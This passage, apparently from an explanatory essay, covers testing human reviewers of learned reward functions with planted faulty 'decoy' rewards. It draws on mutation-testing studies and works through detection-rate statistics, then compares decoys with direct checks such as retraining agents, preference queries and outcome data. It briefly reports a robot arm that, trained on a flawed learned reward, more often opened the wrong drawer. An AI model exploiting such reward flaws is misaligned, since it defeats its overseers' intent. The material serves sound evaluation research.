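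| The decoys have no giveaway cues | Only the decoys have round numbers | Too high |
| Reviewers make their usual effort | They know that some items are faulty and look harder | Too high |
| Reviewers see the usual display | The organisers show them the errands on which each decoy goes wrong | Too high |
| Larger faults are easier to see | A large fault changes several weights consistently | Too high for large faults |

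The last condition can fail even in a simple reward function. Cutting the delivery robot's weights for both people and rough ground to a quarter of their original values can do more harm than cutting only the weight for people. But a reviewer who only checks that the weight for people is higher than the weight for rough ground would object to the smaller fault and approve the larger one.

Some failures make the rate too low instead. If every decoy left out a feature and the real fault was a reversed sign, reviewers would probably find the real fault more easily. Reviewers might also try less hard in a test than when reviewing a robot that starts work next week, or have to use an unfamiliar display, like the physicists who read outlines in a PDF. Even a giveaway cue can lower the rate if a smooth, hand-drawn decoy looks more trustworthy than a noisy learned map.

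Extra effort is less of a problem if it becomes permanent. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) reports that developers who regularly see planted faults write stronger tests in anticipation of them. Reviewers might similarly become more careful with every function if their organisation often hides decoys in its reviews, and the detection rate would then reflect how they normally review.

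When all the failures make decoys easier to find than real faults, the detection rate for decoys becomes an upper bound on the rate for real faults. The organisers should then allow for the reviewers having had bad luck instead of good luck. If reviewers found 16 of 20 decoys, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 93%, so the organisers could conclude only that reviewers probably catch no more than 93% of real faults, which is of little use. A low score would be more informative. If reviewers found only 6 of 20 decoys in such a test, the upper bound would be 51%, and the organisers would have good reason to distrust the review.

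If some failures make decoys easier to detect and others make them harder, the detection rate is neither a minimum nor a maximum for faults nobody planted. The organisers can still use it to compare reviewers or displays.

### The danger of averaging

Suppose the 20 decoys consist of five each of reversed signs, wrong trade-offs, swapped weights and missing features. Reviewers find every decoy of the first three kinds, but only one of the five missing features. That is again 16 of 20, a rate of 80% with a lower bound of 60%. For missing features alone, the lower bound is about 1%, because even reviewers with a true detection rate of 1% would find at least one of five such decoys about 5% of the time.

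The upper bound on the detection rate for missing features is 66%, so the organisers can't say precisely how bad the reviewers are at finding them. But the difference between kinds of fault is unlikely to be luck. If all four kinds were equally easy to find, four misses would all fall within a single kind only about once in 240 tests.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of decoys the organisers chose. They used equal numbers of each kind, but learning algorithms may not produce faults in those proportions. If 60% of real faults were missing features and the true detection rates matched the observed ones, the reviewers would catch 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 20%, or 52%, of real faults.

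Separate bounds for each kind of fault require many more decoys. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers find at least 80% of one kind, the organisers need them to find 14 out of 14 decoys, so four kinds require 56. With four bounds, it is also more likely that at least one is wrong. To be 95% confident in all four together, the organisers can calculate each bound at 98.75% confidence, which raises the requirement to 20 out of 20 for each kind, or 80 decoys in all. A small project would do better to test the one or two kinds of fault it fears most and make no claim about the others.

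### Planted and real faults in software

Software engineers have records of faults that programmers found and fixed, so they can run the same tests on planted faults and real ones. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) used a European Space Agency program called Space, for which they had 38 real faults. They also planted simple faults automatically, for example by deleting a statement or replacing a plus sign with a minus. They then drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests, which on average caught 75% of the planted faults and 77% of the real ones.

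Faults planted by hand, however, were harder to catch. Ten people had put faults into seven smaller programs, trying to make them as realistic as possible. The random sets of tests caught fewer of these faults than of the mutants in the same programs, by an average of 22 percentage points. On average, a single test caught a real fault in Space 14% of the time, but a hand-planted fault in the smaller programs only 3.5% of the time. Mutants were easier to catch in the smaller programs than in Space, so those programs weren't harder to test in general.

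This is partly because the people who prepared the seven programs discarded 38% of the suggested faults for being too easy to catch and another 18% for being too hard. Andrews and colleagues conclude that hand-planted faults make tests look worse than they are. They also suspect that people struggle to judge how hard a planted fault is to detect. If the same is true of reward functions, a panel's score on carefully filtered decoys could be a lower bound on its score for faults nobody planted, but the organisers shouldn't rely on their impression that the decoys are hard.

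Only one of the eight programs had real faults, which is a small basis for a general rule. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reports that a later team repeated the comparison on Space with a different tool and found only a weak correlation between catching mutants and catching real faults.

Just and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants, to test the coupling effect, the idea that tests that catch simple faults will also catch complex ones. For each real fault, they took a set of tests that missed it and added one test that caught it. If the larger set also caught more mutants, they counted the real fault as coupled to those mutants.

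This was true of 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have needed stronger or additional rules for making mutants, and the researchers could not find a suitable rule for the remaining 17%. Most of these came from a wrong algorithm that the programmers had to modify or rewrite. Sets of tests that caught more mutants generally caught more real faults too, but this relationship was negligible or negative for the uncoupled faults.

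A reward function can have faults of that kind too. One example is the reward for distance that the delivery robot could learn if its designers left people out. No single change to the correct weights would reproduce this fault, so a high score on decoys with one altered weight may be only weak evidence that reviewers would catch it.

The match looks worse under a stricter standard. Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, looked for mutants that failed exactly the same tests as a real fault, for the same reasons. They planted mutants only in the lines that programmers had changed to fix the fault, which gave them the best chance of finding a match. Of 144 real faults, 51% had at least one match this close, but only 10% of the 32,002 mutants qualified. Organisers who make a handful of decoys are therefore unlikely to reproduce a particular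 real fault, even if they guess correctly which weight is wrong.

The case for the coupling effect is also weaker for human reviewers than for automatic tests. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, explains that a complex fault is equivalent to several small ones, so a test that catches one of the small faults may catch the complex one if the other small faults don't mask the one it catches. Masking can happen in reward functions. For example, tripling the weights for both distance and people leaves the acceptable detour unchanged. An automatic test also checks the same thing every time, but a reviewer who noticed a wrong weight yesterday may not think to check that weight today.

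Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) note in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* that the correlation between catching mutants and catching real faults largely vanished when Papadakis and colleagues compared sets of tests of the same size. Zhao and colleagues re-examined the question using more than 100,000 tests written by 11 language models. They found that mutants helped to show which models wrote better tests, but only when the original program could be assumed correct.

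The method doesn't work if the program may already contain the fault, because it requires tests that the original program passes and so discards those that would have exposed the fault. Organisers of a decoy test would make the same mistake if they assumed the learned reward was sound and dropped reviewers who objected to it.

All these comparisons share a bias, because they include only real faults that somebody found. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 apparent bug fixes and kept the 357 that they could isolate and reproduce with a test. Faults that nobody has noticed are missing, and they may be the hardest to see. Planted faults could therefore be a worse substitute for unnoticed faults than for the faults in these studies.

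There is less evidence for systems that learn. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) says that no earlier work had systematically checked whether planted faults in deep-learning systems represent real ones. Researchers could check this for reward functions by collecting learned rewards that later caused trouble, mixing them with decoys, and seeing whether reviewers detect both equally often.

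### Estimating how many faults remain

Error seeding, a method associated with the software engineer Harlan Mills, uses planted faults to estimate how many real ones are left. Suppose engineers plant S faults in a program, and testers find s of them along with n real faults. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers have found the same share of each, so the total number of real faults is about

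N ≈ n × S / s

In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. The estimated total is 219 × 100 / 73 = 300 real faults, which leaves 81 to be found.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that real and planted faults are equally hard to find. If testers were only half as likely to find a real fault as a planted one, they would have found 36.5% of the real faults instead of 73%. The total would then be 600 real faults, with 381 still unfound. *Fault-Based Testing* calls the assumptions behind such estimates "troubling", but still considers an estimate with known weaknesses better than a guess.

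QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II* also points out that if engineers plant a single fault and testers find it, the formula implies that the testers have found all the real faults too. Mills added a second calculation to deal with this weakness. Suppose the program has one real fault, as easy to find as each of M planted ones, and the testers stop when they have found every planted fault. Any of the M + 1 faults is equally likely to be the last one they would find, so they miss the real fault with probability 1/(M + 1), which is 50% with one planted fault and 5% with 19.

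Mills's formula suits a large program with many faults better than a reward function with three weights. If reviewers find no real fault in the learned reward, n is 0 and the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining faults, whether the reviewers caught 90% of the decoys or 10%. To interpret a clean result, the organisers also need to consider how likely a fault was before the review.

### What is a pass worth?

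Review power is the probability that a review would catch a real fault of a given type and size. Suppose 30% of learned rewards have such a fault, reviewers object to 10% of sound ones, and the review power is w. The probability that a reward is faulty even though it passed is

P(faulty | passed) = 0.3(1 − w) / [0.3(1 − w) + 0.7 × 0.9]

If 30 of every 100 functions are faulty, reviewers with a review power of 60% would pass 12 of them, along with 63 of the 70 sound ones. A passed function would then be faulty with probability 12/75, or 16%. With a review power of 20%, they would pass 24 faulty functions and the same 63 sound ones, and the probability would be 24/87, or 28%, hardly better than the 30% before the review.

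The prior probability matters just as much. This table keeps the false-alarm rate at 10%:

| Chance of a fault before review | After a pass, power 20% | After a pass, power 60% | After a pass, power 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 28% | 16% | 9% |
| 60% | 57% | 40% | 25% |

Nobody knows which row applies to learned rewards. The closest figure may come from Hungry-Thirsty, where 53% of practitioners submitted a faulty function, but they wrote their functions by hand. If 53% of learned rewards were faulty and reviewers caught 60% of those, a third of the functions that passed would still be faulty.

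The organisers also have to choose a value for w. If reviewers found 16 of 20 decoys and the conditions for a minimum hold, the cautious choice is the lower bound of 60%, which gives 16% in the middle row. Using the observed rate of 80% would give 9%. If the conditions don't hold, neither choice is well justified, and the organisers could instead report how the answer changes with w.

Averaging detection rates across fault types can mislead here too. Suppose reviewers catch every fault except missing features, of which they catch 20%. If missing features make up 60% of real faults, 18 of the 30 faulty functions lack a feature, and reviewers pass 14.4 of them. A function that passed would have a 19% chance (14.4/77.4) of being faulty. The fault would always be a missing feature, so the organisers would know to check for those next.

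Reviewers' objections can be worth investigating even when their approval means little. With a review power of only 20%, reviewers object to 6 of the 30 faulty functions and 7 of the 70 sound ones, so 46% of the functions they reject are faulty.

### Adding reviewers

Several reviewers can catch more faults than one. If each of k reviewers independently catches a fault with probability w, all of them miss it with probability (1 − w)ᵏ. The organisers have to decide how many objections it takes to reject a function. For three reviewers who each catch 60% of faults and object to 10% of sound functions, with a 30% prior:

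| Rule | Review power | False-alarm rate | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 10% | 16% |
| Any of three objects | 94% | 27% | 4% |
| At least two of three object | 65% | 3% | 13% |

Rejecting a function after any objection makes a pass much more reassuring, but it also means rejecting more than a quarter of the sound functions. A majority vote reduces false alarms but barely improves detection, and it makes detection worse for faults that most people miss. If each reviewer had a 20% chance of noticing a fault, at least two of the three would notice it only about 10% of the time. The organisers should therefore investigate a well-explained objection from one reviewer, even if the other two disagree.

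These gains depend on the reviewers missing different faults. Suppose that nobody on the panel would think of 30% of the possible faults, and each reviewer catches six in seven of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, so their individual scores are unchanged. But the three together catch 70% of faults instead of 94%, and a function that passes all three has a 15% chance of being faulty, compared with 16% for one that passes a single reviewer.

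Adding more reviewers could even make a pass less reassuring. Ten such reviewers would still catch only 70% of faults, but if their false alarms were independent, 65% of sound functions would draw at least one objection. Because so few sound functions would pass, 27% of the functions that drew no objections would be faulty.

The organisers can look for shared blind spots by counting how many reviewers caught each decoy. If five reviewers each had an independent 60% chance of catching a decoy, all five would miss it about 1% of the time, and they would probably not all miss any of 20 decoys. If all five missed four of the 20, they would clearly share a weakness. The panel's detection rate should therefore be the share of decoys that at least one reviewer caught, not a figure calculated from individual scores.

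Software inspectors also use the overlap between reviewers to estimate how many faults they all missed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) explains that biologists originally proposed these capture–recapture models to estimate animal populations. In the simplest version, one reviewer finds six faults and another finds five, three of them the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults. On the assumption that he also found half of all the faults, the estimated total is ten. Together they found eight, so two should remain.

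If there were ten more faults that neither reviewer would ever consider, the overlap would be the same and the model would still estimate that two faults remained. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* notes that few studies had compared such estimates with the actual number of defects left in real software documents.

Reviewers with different backgrounds are less likely to share a blind spot. For the delivery robot, the panel could include an engineer, someone who manages the pavements and someone who uses a wheelchair. The people who make the decoys need the same variety, because organisers who trained alongside the reviewers may overlook the same faults and never plant them. The panel could then find every decoy without anyone discovering the shared blind spot. To guard against this, the organisers could ask outsiders to design some of the decoys, without telling them which faults have already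 been considered.

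## Is a decoy test a better use of expert time than testing the reward directly?

A decoy test is usually not the better use of expert time if a project has a single reward function and can safely try it out. The test measures reviewers, so a panel could find every decoy and the team would still know nothing new about the learned reward. Suppose the delivery robot has learned a weight of 2.25 for people when the right weight is 4. Ten hours of decoy judgements could leave that fault undiscovered. The team could find it in a minute by asking the operator whether she would accept a 3-metre detour to avoid one metre near people. She would say yes, but the robot would not take any detour longer than 2.25 metres.

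Direct tests have gaps too, and several depend on human judgement that nobody has measured. A decoy test is more likely to be worth the experts' time when people will rely on expert approval anyway, or when the same panel will review many reward functions.

### Training a new agent

The most obvious direct test is to train a new agent on the finished reward function and watch what it does, as McKinney and colleagues did in 2023. In their two-room experiment, some agents trained on a reward from a single neural network did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost nothing. When they averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed the problem.

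McKinney and colleagues could score the new agents because they had written the true reward themselves. In a real project, somebody has to decide what counts as good behaviour, and a simple success rate can hide a fault. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a simulated robot arm that could occasionally open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it further using Robometer, a learned reward that scores camera images of each attempt. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead trained it on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

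Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy check, scoring a random success higher than a random failure about 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had hardly moved a drawer. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer instead, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises the agent for departing from its original behaviour. If p₀ is the original share of attempts with a certain outcome, and t is a small number for the strength of training, the new share is approximately

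p ≈ p₀ × [1 + t × (average reward for that outcome − average reward for all attempts)]

Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so both outcomes became more common at the expense of low-scoring failures. The formula also gives a test that needs no training. The team records the original agent's attempts, labels the outcomes, and checks whether a bad outcome scores above the attempts it could replace. This test correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of the researchers' studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label by watching videos, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

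But somebody has to think of the wrong drawer as a separate kind of failure before they can count it, so the people running a direct test can have the same blind spots as people reviewing a list of weights.

### Asking about choices

The person whose intentions the reward should represent could instead choose between behaviours. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driving test. The person answers a set of questions once, and a computer checks whether a learned reward favours the behaviours they chose.

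For a reward that is a weighted sum, each answer rules out some of the possible weights. If the operator would take a 3-metre detour to avoid one metre near people, but not a 5-metre one, the weight for people must be between 3 and 5. A learned weight of 2.25 fails, while 3.2 passes. The computer can skip questions about 2-metre and 6-metre detours because the first two answers already imply theirs. The operator never has to interpret a weight, which avoids the mistake that practitioners made in Hungry-Thirsty.

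Brown and colleagues tried the method in a driving simulator with a simulated person whose true reward they knew. The best tests were perfectly accurate, and one needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. Accuracy improved little after 50 answers. But in a small pilot using the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%. They had labelled a reward as sound if the drive it produced "looked reasonable", and they admit that this ignores situations a reasonable driver would seldom reach, so some of the apparent errors may have been errors in the labels.

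The method can also be too strict. When the researchers generated random questions, many compared two poor drives. Almost no reward passed, even though a reward can rank two poor drives in the wrong order and still rank the best drive first. The method also assumes that the person and the robot use the same features. If the delivery robot's designers had left people out of the features, software could have generated questions about distance and rough ground but none about people.

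*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, describes a method meant to find faults in a learned reward that the recordings don't reveal. In their example, a car has only seen dogs cross the road with a person, so it could learn to stop for people with dogs but not for a dog alone. The tester asks the car to explain its reward when a person and a dog cross together, and the explanation shows a low weight for dogs. If the tester rejects this explanation, the computer offers one from another possible reward, and the tester chooses the better explanation. In simulations, accuracy levelled off after 64 such choices when the reward was a weighted sum and 256 when it was a neural network.

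Those numbers assume a tester who is always right, because the researchers did not test people. Even with such a tester, the type of explanation mattered. One type showed how much a feature mattered but not whether it was good or bad, so the tester could learn that dogs were important without learning whether the car was rewarded for avoiding them. This method relies on noticing that a description of a reward is wrong, which is the skill a decoy test measures.

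### Showing the alternative

A reviewer could also see how the reward function scores something the robot didn't do. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) change some of the actions in part of an agent's route and show both versions with the average reward for each. For the delivery robot, the comparison might use total costs. With a weight of 2.25 for people, route B costs 14 and route A costs 14.5, so a reviewer could see that the robot barely prefers the detour to driving past people.

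Generating each pair took about 5 or 15 seconds, depending on the method, so most of the time required would be the reviewer's. Wehner and colleagues have not shown that people learn anything from the pairs. They trained a neural network on 800 pairs in place of a person, and its predicted rewards for new routes correlated at most 0.60 with the real ones. They used only one learned reward, for a rescue game on a grid. A decoy test could show whether reviewers catch more faults with these pairs than with a list of weights.

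### Comparing rewards with outcomes

Where records show how things turned out, the data can judge some decoys without using any expert time. The sepsis study with the shuffled quality scores is an example. A language model had produced the original scores, from 1 to 5, by reading patients' discharge summaries. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* reports how closely the total reward for each patient's treatment followed several outcomes, including these:

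| Reward learned from | Death in hospital | Condition on discharge | Days without organ support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | −0.57 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Original scores, all summaries weighted equally | −0.55 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Shuffled scores | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

The shuffled version was in effect a decoy, and the hospital's records exposed it.

The shuffled version is easy to beat, however, because shuffling removes all the information about individual patients. The middle row is a more demanding comparison. Its reward left out how relevant each discharge summary was to sepsis, yet its correlations were almost the same as the original's. That change may have done little harm, but the small differences suggest that outcome data could also fail to reveal a subtle fault. The correlation with death is also partly built in, since the language model gave scores of 1 and 2 only to patients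 who had died. None of the correlations show that treating patients according to the reward would make them healthier.

Medicine has few other ways to test a reward directly. Doctors can't train a new agent on patients by trial and error, so most research relies on old records. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describes six stages of evidence:

1. Show that the decision problem and the reward make clinical sense.
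2. Check whether the records can support the comparison.
3. Estimate how well the treatment policy would do.
4. Look for subgroups and conditions in which it fails.
5. Test it prospectively, for example in a controlled rollout.
6. Keep monitoring it after deployment.

Review by clinicians and other stakeholders is typical evidence for the first stage. A decoy test can show how much that review is worth, but it can't replace any of the later stages.

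### When people will cite the approval anyway

The best reply to the objection is that expert approval is often treated as evidence even when no one has measured how reliable it is. A hospital committee may become more willing to start a trial after reading that three consultants found the reward clinically sensible. The committee needs to know how often those consultants would have objected to a faulty reward, and testing the reward directly wouldn't show that.

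A decoy test that reviewers fail is especially useful before anyone has relied on their approval. If doctors miss most of the reversed signs in a set of curves, the hospital can change how the curves are displayed or who reviews them. Without the test, the same doctors might have approved the learned reward, and nobody would have had a reason to doubt their judgment.

Decoys can also show whether a direct test catches faulty rewards, often without experts. Brown and colleagues checked their questions on large sets of computer-generated rewards, some sound and some faulty. The delivery robot's team could run its decoys through the operator's two questions about detours. The decoy with a weight of 1 for people would fail, but a decoy that left out rough ground would pass, so the team would know to add a question about it.

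### What ten expert hours buy

Suppose five experts can each spare two hours for the delivery robot. Each needs 20 minutes for instructions and debriefing, which leaves 500 minutes in total. Judging a reward function takes 10 minutes, while comparing two routes or watching a recorded errand takes two minutes. These times are guesses for illustration, and they leave out the organisers' work and the cost of computing.

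| Use of the 500 minutes | What the experts do | Example of a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy test | Judge 25 decoys and 25 sound functions | They find 20 decoys, so their detection rate is probably at least 62% |
| Direct checks | Compare 60 pairs of routes and watch 190 errands | They see no bad errands, so probably fewer than 1.6% are bad |

Both limits have 95% confidence and assume independent observations. The first would be lower if some experts were much better than others. The second applies only to errands like those in the recordings.

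The experts still have to review the learned reward after the decoy test, because the test only measures how reliable their approval would be.

The direct checks could find the fault itself. On the earlier errands with detours of up to 8 metres, a robot with a weight of 2.25 for people chooses wrongly whenever the detour is between 2.25 and 4 metres. That is about 22% of errands, or roughly 42 of the 190, so the experts would be very unlikely to miss them all. But they would have only a 17% chance of seeing a fault that affected one errand in 1,000, and no chance of seeing one that appeared only in a neighbourhood missing from the recordings.

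The 1.6% limit also assumes that the experts recognise every bad errand. If they recognised only half, the limit would rise to about 3.1%. The team could measure the share they recognise by slipping in some recordings of a robot trained on a decoy.

The team could also split the time. Each expert could judge two decoys and two sound functions in 40 minutes, leaving enough time for the 60 comparisons and 90 errands. If no errand were bad, the limit would rise from 1.6% to 3.3%. With only 10 decoy judgements, the team would learn more from a bad result than from a good one. If the experts detected the decoy in two of the 10 judgements, their true detection rate would probably be no more than 51%, and the team could stop relying on their approval. If they detected it in eight, the rate might still be as low as 49%.

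### Choosing between them

The delivery robot's team should start with direct checks. It can test the robot in a simulator or on a quiet street, the operator can say which routes she prefers, and bad behaviour is fairly easy to recognise. If the checks reveal a fault, the team will have to change the reward, and it will have saved the experts from reviewing a version that nobody will use. If nobody plans to cite the experts' opinion of the weights, the team may never need a decoy test.

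A decoy test is more worthwhile for an organisation that reviews many similar reward functions. Ten hours of decoy judgements spread over 20 reviews come to half an hour per review, whereas the team has to repeat the direct checks for every function. This saves time only if the reviewers and the kind of display stay the same and the likely faults are similar. If the display changes, the team would need to run at least a small new test.

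A hospital has the strongest reason to run a decoy test, even for a single reward, because it can't safely watch a new agent treat patients and because clinicians' approval may influence whether a trial goes ahead. If it has suitable records, it should still begin with the shuffled-score control, which takes none of the clinicians' time. If the real reward does no better than the shuffled one, there is no point in asking a panel to review it.
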